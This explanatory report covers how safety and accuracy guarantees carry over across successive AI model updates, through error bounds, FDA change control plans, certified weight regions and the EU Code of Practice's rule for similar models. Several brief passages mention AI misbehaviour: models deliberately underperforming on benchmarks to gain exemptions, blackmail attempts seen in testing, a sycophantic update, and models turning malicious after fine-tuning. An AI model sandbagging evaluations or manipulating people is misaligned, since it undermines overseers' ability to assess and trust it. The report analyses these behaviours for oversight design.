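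All these policies use averages, which can hide harm to a small group of patients. If 5% of people with a disease have an unusual form of it, and sensitivity for them falls from 80% to zero, overall sensitivity falls by only 4 points, which is within the margin. Feng and colleagues note that an assessor can measure accuracy separately for each group, but someone has to identify the groups first.

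### What carries over after many updates

The same problem affects the checks in earlier sections, though not all of them. If every update changes each score by at most ε, then *k* updates change it by at most *k*ε:

|version *k* − version 0| ≤ |version 1 − version 0| + … + |version *k* − version (*k* − 1)| ≤ *k*ε.

The total change reaches *k*ε if all *k* updates move the score in the same direction. If the directions were random and independent, the typical total would be about √*k* times ε. For 100 updates of 0.01, that is 0.1 instead of 1.0. But an assessor cannot assume the directions are random, because a developer who keeps training towards the same goal may keep pushing the scores the same way.

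The next table applies similar reasoning to other guarantees. In each row, every update meets the guarantee relative to its immediate predecessor, and all the checks cover the same inputs.

| Guarantee for each update | What follows after *k* updates, relative to the first version |
|---|---|
| Same top answer on every input | Same top answer on every input |
| Fails only where its predecessor failed | Fails only where the first version failed |
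| Every score changes by at most ε | Every score has changed by at most *k*ε |
| Top answer changes on at most a share *p* of inputs | Top answer differs on at most a share *kp* |
| No answer becomes more than *r* times as likely | No answer is more than *r*^*k* times as likely |
| KL divergence of at most *d* nats | No fixed limit on the divergence |
| δ-Top-1 equivalence | No guarantee of agreement |

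The first two guarantees hold after any number of updates because they allow no loss. But twelve monthly updates that each change the top answer on at most 1% of inputs could together change it on 12%. If the checks cover different inputs, each conclusion holds only for the inputs that every check covers.

### Agreement that disappears at the third version

δ-Top-1 equivalence, which requires two versions to agree wherever the older one is confident, can fail after only two updates. The table shows one input for three versions of a classifier, with a confidence threshold of 0.9.

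| Version | Top label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | benign | 0.95 |
| 2 | benign | 0.60 |
| 3 | malignant | 0.99 |

Version 1's confidence is high enough for the requirement to apply, and version 2 gives the same label, so the first check passes. Version 2's confidence of 0.60 is below the threshold, so the second check places no restriction on version 3. Both updates pass, even though version 3 gives a different label from version 1 on an input where version 1 had high confidence.

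A developer can close this gap by also limiting how far the scores move. If every score moves by at most ε, the odds on the top label (its softmax confidence divided by the combined confidence of all other labels) fall by at most a factor of *e*^(2ε).

If version 1 has a confidence of 0.99 in a label, the odds are 99. With an ε of 0.2, the odds under version 2 are at least 99/1.49, or about 66, so version 2 has a confidence of at least 0.985 in the same label. Checking version 3 against version 2 with a threshold of 0.985 therefore covers every input on which version 1 had a confidence of at least 0.99. Checking a fourth version against the third would need a threshold of about 0.978. Each lower threshold covers more inputs, so the proof becomes harder to obtain as the series continues.

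### A fixed reference or a total budget

Comparing every new version directly with one fixed reference prevents small changes from building up unnoticed. The classifier in the first section could tolerate any change in its scores smaller than 0.25. As long as each new version's scores stay within that distance of the original's, the number of updates doesn't matter. Updates that cancel each other out leave the full 0.25 available for later changes.

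Alternatively, the developer can add up the limits for all updates since the last full assessment and stop when the total reaches the original slack. If the first two updates moved the scores by up to 0.10 and 0.08, the third has to move them by less than 0.07. This is useful when the developer no longer has the original version to run, but it is more restrictive because an update that reverses an earlier one still adds to the total.

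The threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy combined both ideas by counting capability gains and fine-tuning since the last comprehensive evaluation. If Anthropic measured the gains correctly, a series of small releases could not postpone the next comprehensive evaluation indefinitely.

The reference version has to be good enough for the purpose. The simulation with rising and falling proposals shows what happens when it is too weak. An assessor who can measure accuracy directly can also set a fixed requirement, such as "sensitivity of at least 80%". Comparison with the reference version then shows whether an update performs worse on the same patients, and the requirement shows whether its performance is still acceptable.

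### When the patients change

A fixed reference version can become less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change. If its sensitivity falls from 85% to 70%, an update that is no worse than the reference may no longer be good enough to use. This is another reason to keep a fixed requirement.

Changing conditions can also undermine the error limits. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues proposed versions that were worse than the approved one on average but better at certain times. The strict policy sometimes tested a proposal at a favourable time and approved it. Sensitivity ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the version that never changed. The policy still worked when conditions changed but the proposals were always worse. The researchers recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using their policies.

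A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), lets the software decline to answer. Its method weights many approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, by how well they have worked on recent patients. It can also average the predictions of several versions instead of choosing one. The method learns to decline more often when accuracy drops are common, and it approves good updates quickly when conditions are stable.

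The method guarantees that the average loss does not exceed the loss assigned to abstaining plus a chosen margin. Suppose a completely wrong prediction has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of 0.2 and the margin is 0.05. The average loss then stays at or below 0.25, even if the manufacturer proposes bad updates. Software that always abstained would also meet this limit, with a loss of 0.2, so the guarantee alone does not ensure that the software is useful.

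It also depends on two demanding assumptions: that conditions change only by a limited amount at each step, and that the manufacturer obtains correct diagnoses for a random sample of current patients every time. For a test that predicts cancer, the correct answer might not be available for years. Feng also excludes software that predicts the effect of a treatment, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment.

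### The FDA's rules

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explained how manufacturers should use such approval, and the agency issued the current version in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can break the law.

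A plan has three parts. It describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a change fails the agreed tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it has to record the result and leave the change out.

In the 2024 text, the FDA asked manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Comparison with the original guards against a gradual decline, and comparison with the latest version can reveal the loss of a recent improvement. The FDA also asked how each change would affect the others and what their cumulative impact would be, which would cover combined effects like the one OpenAI suspected in its GPT-4o update. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the August 2025 version still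 requires manufacturers to assess changes both individually and in combination.

One of the FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the plan, the false-alarm rate must improve significantly, while sensitivity must stay within a stated margin of the original device's. The permitted loss of sensitivity therefore does not grow with repeated retraining. If the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission before advertising that ability, because the plan included no tests for it.

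Reusing the same test data for several updates creates another problem, which the FDA raises as a question for manufacturers. They can learn enough about the data to produce versions that do well on those cases without doing better on new patients. The comparison with the original device would then make the update look better than it is. Feng and colleagues avoid this in their policies by testing each proposed update only on data collected after the manufacturer proposed it.

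### Chains of similar devices

Even when a plan fixes the reference for one device, the reference can change from one device to the next. Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 668 of 691 AI devices on the FDA's list (96.7%) had taken this route. A cleared device can then become the predicate for another, so the comparisons can form a long chain.

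The law partly protects against creep. If a predicate has a change control plan, the manufacturer of a new device has to compare the new device with the version of the predicate the FDA cleared, without any changes later made under the plan. Updates the FDA has not reviewed individually therefore cannot become the new standard simply because they are on the market. But once the FDA has cleared a later version that includes those updates, that version can serve as a predicate.

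Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 90% and its plan allows a loss of up to 5 percentage points. Updates lower sensitivity to 85%, and the manufacturer then submits that version for clearance with a new plan. If the FDA clears it and accepts the same margin again, later updates could lower sensitivity to 80%. The FDA could prevent this by rejecting the second plan or requiring a smaller margin. It expects the manufacturer to summarize earlier changes and report the device's current performance, but it does not intend to review again whether changes made under the old plan were adequate.

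These chains are common enough for this to matter. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) examined 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) process in 2024, of which 126 relied on a single predicate. The 155 devices had 141 different primary predicates, and 50 of those, more than a third, did not use AI. This difference in technology makes it harder to judge what the equivalence covers.

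These counts do not show that accuracy fell along the chains. To find out, researchers would have to test early and late devices from the same chain on the same patients. Clearance does not supply that comparison. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026), a review of AI tools that analyse deposits in the heart's arteries, notes that clearance establishes equivalence to a predicate, but not that current devices give comparable measurements or that patients benefit. Two devices could each be equivalent to the same older one and still give different measurements, for the same reason that two updates within ε of one version can be up to 2ε apart.

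## A region of weights certified in advance

A fixed requirement, such as "at least 90% accuracy", prevents small losses from building up, but a developer normally has to test every new version against it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do most of that work once, before any update. They prove that every setting of the weights in a region around the base version meets the requirement, then keep later versions inside the region. They call this region a locally invariant domain.

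The definition uses a measure of error, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and a limit δ on the average error. A region is a locally invariant domain if it is in one piece, contains the base version, and every weight setting in it has an average error of at most δ over the inputs the model will receive. Such a region exists only if the base version meets this limit. The base version alone then counts as a region, but it leaves no room for updates, so the aim is to find a large one.

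### Bounding every model in a box

The full set of acceptable weight settings usually has an irregular shape that nobody can compute. The researchers look for a box inside it, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Even a small box contains infinitely many models, so they use interval bound propagation. For a given input, this method calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could take as the weights vary within their limits.

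For example, suppose a network receives the input 1, multiplies it by 2 and applies ReLU. It then multiplies the result by 3.0 to score the correct label and by 2.5 to score a wrong one. The scores are 6 and 5, so the correct label leads by 1. The table shows what happens when some of the three weights can change.

| Weights that can change | Correct label's score | Wrong label's score | Smallest lead according to the bounds | True smallest lead |
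|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both last-layer weights, by 0.1 | 5.8 to 6.2 | 4.8 to 5.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First-layer weight, by 0.1 | 5.7 to 6.3 | 4.75 to 5.25 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| All three weights, by 0.1 | 5.51 to 6.51 | 4.56 to 5.46 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| First-layer weight, by 0.2 | 5.4 to 6.6 | 4.5 to 5.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The method compares the correct label's lowest possible score with the wrong label's highest. If the correct label's score is still higher, every model in the box gets this input right. In the last row, the method proves nothing, although no model in that box gets the input wrong. This is because the method treats the two ranges as independent, when changing the first-layer weight raises or lowers both scores together.

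Repeating this for many labelled examples gives the box's certified accuracy, the share of examples that every model in it provably gets right. No model in the box can do worse than this on those examples, and most will do better. For instance, one model might misclassify the first example and another the second. Both examples then count as errors in the certified accuracy, even if no single model gets both wrong.

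### Finding the box and staying inside it

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the base version and choose a minimum accuracy.
2. Search for a large box around it, widening the limits while the bounds still meet the minimum. Accuracy changes in jumps, which a gradient-based search cannot follow, so the search uses the probability of the correct label instead.
3. Calculate the certified accuracy of the finished box.
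4. After each step of later training, move any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit. If the range is 0.8 to 1.4 and training moves the weight to 1.5, it becomes 1.4.

The last step, called projection, works with any training algorithm and any data, including data chosen by an attacker. An assessor who receives a finished update only has to check that every weight is within its limits.

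The idea of certifying a box of weights is older. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) used it in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* to try to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new tasks. Their method, InterContiNet, starts with a wide box and shrinks it until the bounds certify enough of the training examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for the largest box they can find. In their two-task timing test, finding the box took about 13 seconds, compared with 52 for InterContiNet. Training with their method took 43 seconds in total, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

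### Why this works when a plain drift limit does not

A proof that drift is small restricts "how parameters change, not how the model behaves", as *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* puts it. A certified box also restricts how the weights change, but its limits are derived from the property being certified. Suppose a simple network reads handwritten digits, and one of its weights multiplies a corner pixel that is always zero. That weight can take any value without affecting the answer, while a weight that helps separate 3 from 8 may be able to change very little. A limit on the overall size of the drift treats the two weights alike.

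The box also solves the problem of units from the first section. It measures the base version's slack in weights, so nobody has to convert a change in weights into a change in scores.

The guarantee holds for any number of later updates, as long as the weights stay inside the box. As with any fixed reference, though, a later version can perform worse than an earlier one and still meet the certified minimum.

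### Several requirements at once

If a model has to meet several requirements, the developer can find a box for each and keep the weights where all the boxes overlap. For example, if one requirement allows a weight to range from 0.8 to 1.4 and another from 1.1 to 1.7, the weight has to stay between 1.1 and 1.4.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use this when a model learns a series of tasks. After each task, they find a new box around the current version and intersect it with the earlier ones. The current version is inside the earlier boxes, so the overlap contains at least that version if it also meets the new requirement. But the overlap can never grow, so the model may eventually have no room left to learn. In an experiment by Wołczyk and colleagues, the network could still learn after 20 image tasks.

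A developer who has kept some data from the earlier tasks can avoid the shrinking by restarting the search around the newest version and looking for one box that meets all the requirements. This box may include weight settings outside the old boxes.

### Certified and actual accuracy

The certified accuracy can be far below the accuracy a model achieves. In one experiment by Wołczyk and colleagues, a network learned to classify pictures of clothing and reached 95.3% on its first task. With the strictest setting, the method guaranteed at least about 90.5% accuracy on that task from then on. With the loosest setting, it guaranteed only about 5%, though actual accuracy stayed above 90% throughout.

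Their guarantees were very weak on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. They set the guaranteed accuracy at a tenth of the accuracy reached in training. Two of the three versions of the test had only two possible answers, so guessing at random would have beaten the guarantee. The networks actually averaged 72.6% and 69.5% accuracy in those two versions.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their own method on four kinds of task:

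- **Split-MNIST.** A small network with two convolutional layers and one final layer learned handwritten digits two at a time. Accuracy on earlier digits was about as good as with established methods that have no guarantee. In the harder versions, where the network wasn't told which pair a digit belonged to, average accuracy fell as the number of tasks grew.
- **Split-CIFAR.** A larger image network learned pairs such as cat and truck. After the first pair, the researchers retrained only its last layer.
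- **Hate speech.** The researchers used five language models to turn comments into lists of numbers, and trained a one-layer classifier on each model's output. They then updated the classifiers on five other collections of hateful and harmless text.
- **Sentiment.** Similar classifiers learned to label English text as negative, neutral or positive, then learned from text in other languages.

In the two language tasks, the certificates covered accuracy on the original data, with each label weighted equally. The paper plots certified and actual accuracy but doesn't tabulate them, and describes the certified margins as conservative but large enough for useful updates. Staying inside the box sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data.

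The language models themselves never changed in these experiments, so the results do not show that the method can certify fine-tuning a language model. The experiments also avoid the method's main weakness, because the bounds on each example's scores are exact when only one final layer can change, as in the first row of the table above.

### Early layers with no room to change

The bounds become looser when earlier layers can change too, because any range in an early layer passes through every later layer, and each can loosen the estimate further. The search therefore tends to give the last layers wide ranges and the early layers very narrow ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that this can effectively freeze the early layers of a deep network.

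A larger box is not always more useful either. In one run, the search was still enlarging the box after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task had appeared early. The later growth was mostly in weights that had little effect on the output. The researchers therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them when the next task arrives.

The certified region can leave very little room for learning a new task. In the hardest version of Split-MNIST, a network whose weights were confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second pair of digits. Performance improved when the researchers used a few examples of the second task to decide which weights most needed room, but this requires the developer to know roughly what the next update is for.

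### What a sample can certify

The requirement concerns every input the model will receive, but the certified accuracy comes from a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the allowance for this. With *N* random examples and a probability β of being wrong, the true certified accuracy is at least

accuracy on the sample − √(ln(1/β) / (2*N*)).

One sample can cover all of the infinitely many models in the box. For each example, the method records whether every model in the box provably gets it right. The inequality applies to the average of those results, and no model in the box can have a lower average accuracy.

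| Examples in the sample | Allowance at 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 200 | 10.7 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 |

To guarantee 90% accuracy from 10,000 examples, a developer therefore needs a certified accuracy of about 91.5% on the sample. The allowance is larger for less common labels. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 comments are hateful, the allowance for accuracy on hateful comments is 4.8 points. The version of the method that keeps old data recalculates the box using 200 examples of each task, and a guarantee based on only 200 examples would need an allowance of 10.7 points.

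A failure on one input in 100,000 changes accuracy by 0.001 percentage points, about 1/1,500 of the allowance for 10,000 examples. A sample of that size has a 90% chance of containing no such input. For very low failure rates, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives a tighter limit. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) uses it to decide when a compressed medical model can replace the original. But even if the method certified all 10,000 examples, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be about one in 2,200. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take about 460,000 examples without a failure.

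The guarantee also allows rare failures to become common. With a minimum accuracy of 90%, an update can fail on any 10% of inputs, including inputs the base version always handled correctly. If the base version gave a harmful answer once in 100,000 requests, the update could give it once in ten without violating the certificate. The method can therefore support the claim that a model is at least 90% accurate on inputs like these, but not the claim that it never gives a particular type of output.

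### Which data shaped the box

The allowance is valid only if the developer fixes the box before drawing the sample that certifies it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that they estimate the error on data held out during training, but the algorithm in their appendix uses one dataset both to train the model and to find the box, with no separate set for the certificate. Even examples held out of training would not be valid for the certificate if the search for the box used them. Unless the experiments used a separate set that the algorithm omits, the certified accuracies apply to the examples used to find the boxes and may be too high for new ones. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* states that its guarantees come from the training set.

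Suppose one weight matters only for sevens written with a crossbar, and the examples used in the search contain none. The search can widen that weight's range and the certified accuracy will stay high, even if some models in the box misread every crossed seven. A fresh random sample would tend to include crossed sevens in their usual proportion, which would lower the certified accuracy. Certified accuracy on training data can be even more misleading. The addition network in an earlier section had memorised its training pairs by epoch 1,400 but got most other pairs wrong. A small enough box around that version could have a certified accuracy of nearly 100% on the training pairs.

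A larger sample does not necessarily solve this. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) constructs a case in which choosing a model after seeing the sample invalidates an error limit that should shrink as the sample grows, even though the model has only one adjustable number.

The remedy is to use separate datasets to train the model, find the box and certify it. If the developer saves several boxes, the certificate also has to allow for the choice among them. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* does this by fixing its candidate rules independently of the certification sample and dividing the permitted chance of error among them. The language experiments saved a box every 20 steps of a 700-step search, giving 35 boxes. Dividing a 1% chance of error among them raises the allowance for 10,000 examples only from 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points.

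Once a box has been certified with a fresh sample, later updates that stay inside it need no new sample, because the result already covers every model in the box. This holds even if the developer trains those updates on the certification data. But if the developer calculates a new box around a later version, that box needs its own fresh sample.

### When a developer can list every relevant input

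Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, avoid sampling by applying the same kind of box to problems small enough to list in full. In one problem, an agent has to cross a frozen lake, drawn as a four-by-four grid, and reach a goal without falling into a hole. The researchers list every square where at least one move could lead into a hole, along with the safe moves from that square. They then look for a box of weights in which the agent's top-ranked move is safe on every listed square. If the base version fails this test, the method stops without producing a box.

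To search for the box, they need a smooth measure that implies safety, so they use the total probability of the safe moves. If a square has two safe moves and their total exceeds two thirds, at least one has a probability above one third. The unsafe moves together have less than one third, so none of them can rank first.

The researchers then trained the agent on a second map with holes in different places. The table gives averages over ten runs. The comparison method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task but sets no firm limit.

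| Training on the new map | Listed squares with a safe top move, old map | Crossings without a fall, old map | Reached the goal, old map | Reached the goal, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base version) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Certified box | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

An unrestricted update changed the top move from safe to unsafe on only 12% of the listed squares, but the agent then fell in 90% of its crossings of the old map. The certified box prevented this without reducing success on the new map. On larger grids, up to eight by eight squares, the box still kept the agent safe on the old map but modestly reduced performance on the new one.

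The proof covers only the old map, so an update inside the box could still lead the agent into a hole on the new map. It also assumes that the agent always takes its top-ranked move. On a square with two safe moves, the unsafe moves can have a combined probability of almost one third. An agent that chose its moves at random according to their probabilities, as language models often choose words, could therefore fall into a hole despite the certificate.

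## The European rule for models similar to one already assessed

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), published on 10 July 2025, exempts a "similarly safe or safer model" from several duties if it compares well with a model that counts as safe. A rule that spares developers repeated assessments has to rely on benchmarks and expert judgement, because nobody can list every relevant input to a large language model.

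The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The rule is in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is presumed under the Act to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

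Before releasing such a model, a signatory normally has to identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether that risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the process. The process always covers four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. The similarity rule applies to each risk separately, so a model can count as similar for weapons but not for cyberattacks.

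### The conditions

The comparison starts from a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code appeared, or its developer has completed the full process, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.
2. The company relying on it knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for a company's own models. Another developer's model can also serve, but only if the company has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including the weights.
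3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. After identifying the new model's risks, the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model's scores on relevant, light-weight benchmarks are all equal to the reference model's or lower, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
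3. The company knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is greater.

The company has to allow a safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model, and it has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. Each comparison is between two single versions, so the company cannot use a whole product line as its reference.

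A weaker model can qualify even if the company trained it separately from the reference model, because the rule limits increases in risk, not the size of the change. The rule therefore resembles a non-inferiority trial more than a proof that two networks give nearly the same outputs.

### Which duties fall away

| Duty | When a company is exempt |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model before release | The model is similar for the risk in question |
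| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | The model is similar for the risk in question |
| Update the report to the AI Office at least every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | The model is similar for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the model's report | The model is similar |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework | All the company's models are similar |

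The Code contains no equivalent exemption from the company's own evaluations. It lets companies reuse parts of a model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and it refers in passing to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for similar models. The Code therefore leaves unclear how much internal testing a company may omit.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the perspective of an imaginary developer, is fairly permissive about similar models. The developer may run lighter evaluations to confirm that such a model "remains within established bounds", reduce outside evaluation and monitoring, and simplify its reports. The developer still watches for unexpected behaviour, records its reasons and fully assesses every risk for which the model is not similar.

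Suppose this developer has fully assessed one model and then trains a smaller one that scores lower on every biology and hacking benchmark. The developer plans to let the smaller model run commands on customers' computers, which the reference model could not do. The developer might reasonably skip the outside evaluation for biological weapons, but to skip it for cyberattacks or loss of control, it would have to show that the new access adds no material risk.

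METR does not present the framework as a recommendation. In a November 2025 revision, it added that it did not believe the example "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

### The case for the rule

For most risks and methods, the Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for a full evaluation. At 20 days each, a company that released ten versions in nineteen months, as DeepSeek did under one product name, would need 200 business days to evaluate them one after another, about half the working days in that period. Much of the work would repeat earlier findings if most versions were minor updates or cheaper, weaker models.

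Samwald and colleagues base the rule on proportionality, meaning that the effort should match the risk and companies need not repeat assessments that still apply. In *EU AI Act*, a comment on the third draft of the Code, the open-model host Hugging Face welcomed the draft's efforts to avoid duplicated work on derived models. Exempting a weaker, similar model also leaves outside testers, some of whom already get only days with a new model, more time for models with new abilities.

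Developers also know things about their models that can't be learned from benchmarks. A company that compressed a large model into a small one knows what data it used and which safeguards it kept, so it can judge what the change might have affected. An outsider would have to infer much of this from the two models' behaviour. But the company also benefits from a finding of similarity, which is why its duty to justify that finding to the AI Office matters.

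### How the rule fits the three premises

Carrying over an old verdict requires slack in the earlier model, a limit on the change, and evidence that the change is smaller than the slack. The full process provides some slack, because a company must include a safety margin when it judges a risk acceptable. The margin allows for problems such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities. The company's report must describe the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the judgement would no longer hold. However, the company may express the risk as a category such as "moderate", which cannot be compared directly with a benchmark score.

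A model released before the Code can serve as a reference without such an assessment. This exception becomes less useful to leading developers as models improve, because a new model can rely on an old one only if it is barely more capable. The exception could still cover a small model released in 2026 whose reference was never fully assessed. The only protection then is that the company must have no reasonable grounds to think the reference is unsafe, and a company that has done little testing may have few such grounds.

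The rule allows no material increase in risk, so there is no need to compare the change with the slack. If the reference model's risk is acceptable and the new model's is no greater, the new model's is acceptable too, but it is difficult to show that the risk is no greater.

### What light benchmarks can establish

Benchmarks are most informative about harm that depends on ability. If a model does worse than the reference on a wide range of difficult virology tasks, it is unlikely to be much more helpful to someone making a biological weapon. Even here the inference is imperfect because, as METR notes, benchmark scores don't map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm. A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models once both get nearly everything right. The Code requires benchmarks to be at least state of the art, which should exclude many benchmarks with this problem.

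Scores on small benchmarks depend heavily on chance. Suppose the reference model can answer 50% of a certain type of question and the new model can answer 55%. If each takes a separate random test of 200 questions, the new model has about a 16% chance of scoring no higher than the reference, and so passing. With three independent benchmarks, its chance of passing all of them falls to about 0.4%. But a new model with exactly the same ability as the reference would pass all three only about one time in eight, so a company will want some allowance for error, and any allowance also makes more capable models more likely to pass.

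The safety margin should instead require the new model to score below the reference. On one of these tests, the new model would need to score about 8 points lower for the company to be 95% confident that it is no better. With 2,000 questions, about 2.6 points would be enough. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the uncertainty. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide" margin but gives no figure, so two companies could reach different conclusions from the same scores.

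A model might also score lower because it is deliberately underperforming. In most assessments this would lead the company to underestimate a risk, but under the similarity rule it could also result in an exemption. To prevent this, the Code requires companies to run the benchmarks with methods that draw out a model's full abilities and reduce the risk of deception. Outside evaluators could check whether a company had done this well, but the Code no longer requires them once the company concludes that the model is similar.

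Benchmarks of ability give much less information about what a model tends to do. The models that researchers fine-tuned on bad advice started giving malicious answers without needing any new skill, and OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in mathematics and coding. For loss of control and manipulation, the comparison therefore depends mostly on the condition about known differences. That condition covers tendencies but does not specify which ones to measure, so a company that did not test for sycophancy or deception would miss differences that such tests would find. The requirement to consider other reasonable grounds limits the advantage of not testing but cannot remove it.

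### Whether references can form a chain

A reference model released after the Code must have completed the full process. The Code has no express rule on whether a model that used the similarity exemptions meets this requirement, and there are arguments on both sides.

The stronger argument is that it does not. If a reference later loses its status, the company may have to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for the models that relied on it, which implies that those models had not completed the process. Companies are also expected to interpret the Code's provisions in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and a long chain of limited comparisons would serve that aim poorly.

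On the other hand, every model has to go through the process before release, and outside evaluation is required "unless" the model is similar. A company could argue that a similar model without outside evaluation has still completed everything the process required. The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs to promote consistent use of the Code, would be a natural place to settle the question.

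The answer matters because the Code lets companies disregard minor gains. Suppose a company treats a rise of 2 points on a hacking benchmark as minor. If every version has to be compared with the last fully assessed model, the total gain stays at about 2 points. If each similar version can become the next reference, ten releases could add 20 points without an outside evaluation. The FDA's rules for medical devices allow a similar decline through chains of predicates, although the agency reviews each new device before it goes on sale.

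The reference model can change even without chains. A company may complete the full process for a more capable model, find its risks acceptable with stronger safeguards, and use that model as the reference from then on. This is much less worrying because a new assessment supports the higher level.

### When a reference model loses its status

If new evidence shows that a reference model was not safe, the models that relied on it can no longer do so. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference model or fulfil all the duties from which those models had been exempt.

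A company cannot rely on the six-month limit to keep a model it knows to be dangerous on the market, because other duties can apply sooner. The Code lists a serious incident involving a similar model as an example of grounds for updating a model's report within a reasonable time. If the risks turn out to be unacceptable, the company must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

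Finding the fault at all may be the larger problem. Outside evaluators who study the reference model after its release could find a fault that also affects its successors. But the duty to give them access covers only versions on the market. If the company retires the reference model and keeps only the exempt successor in service, the Code no longer requires it to give outsiders free access to either model for that risk. The company must still monitor the successor itself, for example through user feedback.

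### How developers have relied on earlier assessments

Anthropic's release documents contain two arguments that resemble the European rule. In August 2025, the company did not repeat its comprehensive evaluation for Claude Opus 4.1 because the model was below the "notably more capable" threshold in the company's policy. The Code is stricter, since a model well below that threshold could still score clearly higher than its reference model on a relevant benchmark.

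Opus 4 went on sale in May 2025, and that date alone could satisfy the Code's first condition for a reference. But a company must also have no reasonable grounds to believe the reference's risks are unacceptable, so the blackmail attempts Anthropic had seen in testing would matter when deciding whether Opus 4 could serve as a reference for loss of control.

Anthropic's 2026 comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5 is closer to the European rule, because Anthropic considered both capability and alignment, which correspond roughly to the Code's conditions on benchmarks and known differences. Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 also provided direct evidence about the tendencies that capability benchmarks miss.

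OpenAI mostly reported no statistically significant difference for the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6. That alone would not satisfy the European rule, which requires the company to allow for measurement errors.

### Updates by the original developer

The similarity rule does not apply to many updates, because the Commission does not treat them as new models. According to the guidelines quoted in METR's revision, everything a provider develops from the same large pretraining run "forms part of the same model's lifecycle". A fine-tuned model therefore counts as a new version of a model that already has a report.

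For such a version, the company must decide whether the change materially undermines its earlier reasons for finding the risks acceptable. The Code's examples include material changes in capabilities or tendencies through further training, access to additional tools, and more computation when the model is used. If a deliberate change undermines those reasons, the company must complete the full process and update its report before releasing the change.

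The company makes this judgement before any full assessment, so it could underestimate the change, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update. The Code partly addresses this risk by requiring lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life. METR's imaginary developer runs these tests after each phase of later training, whenever effective compute doubles, and before giving the model new tools.

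### Companies that modify someone else's model

A different rule applies when a company fine-tunes another developer's model. Recital 109 of the AI Act limits the company's obligations to the modification, so it would, for example, add information about the changes and new training data to the existing documentation. As with a diff-only check, the company is responsible for the change, and the original provider's documents cover the rest.

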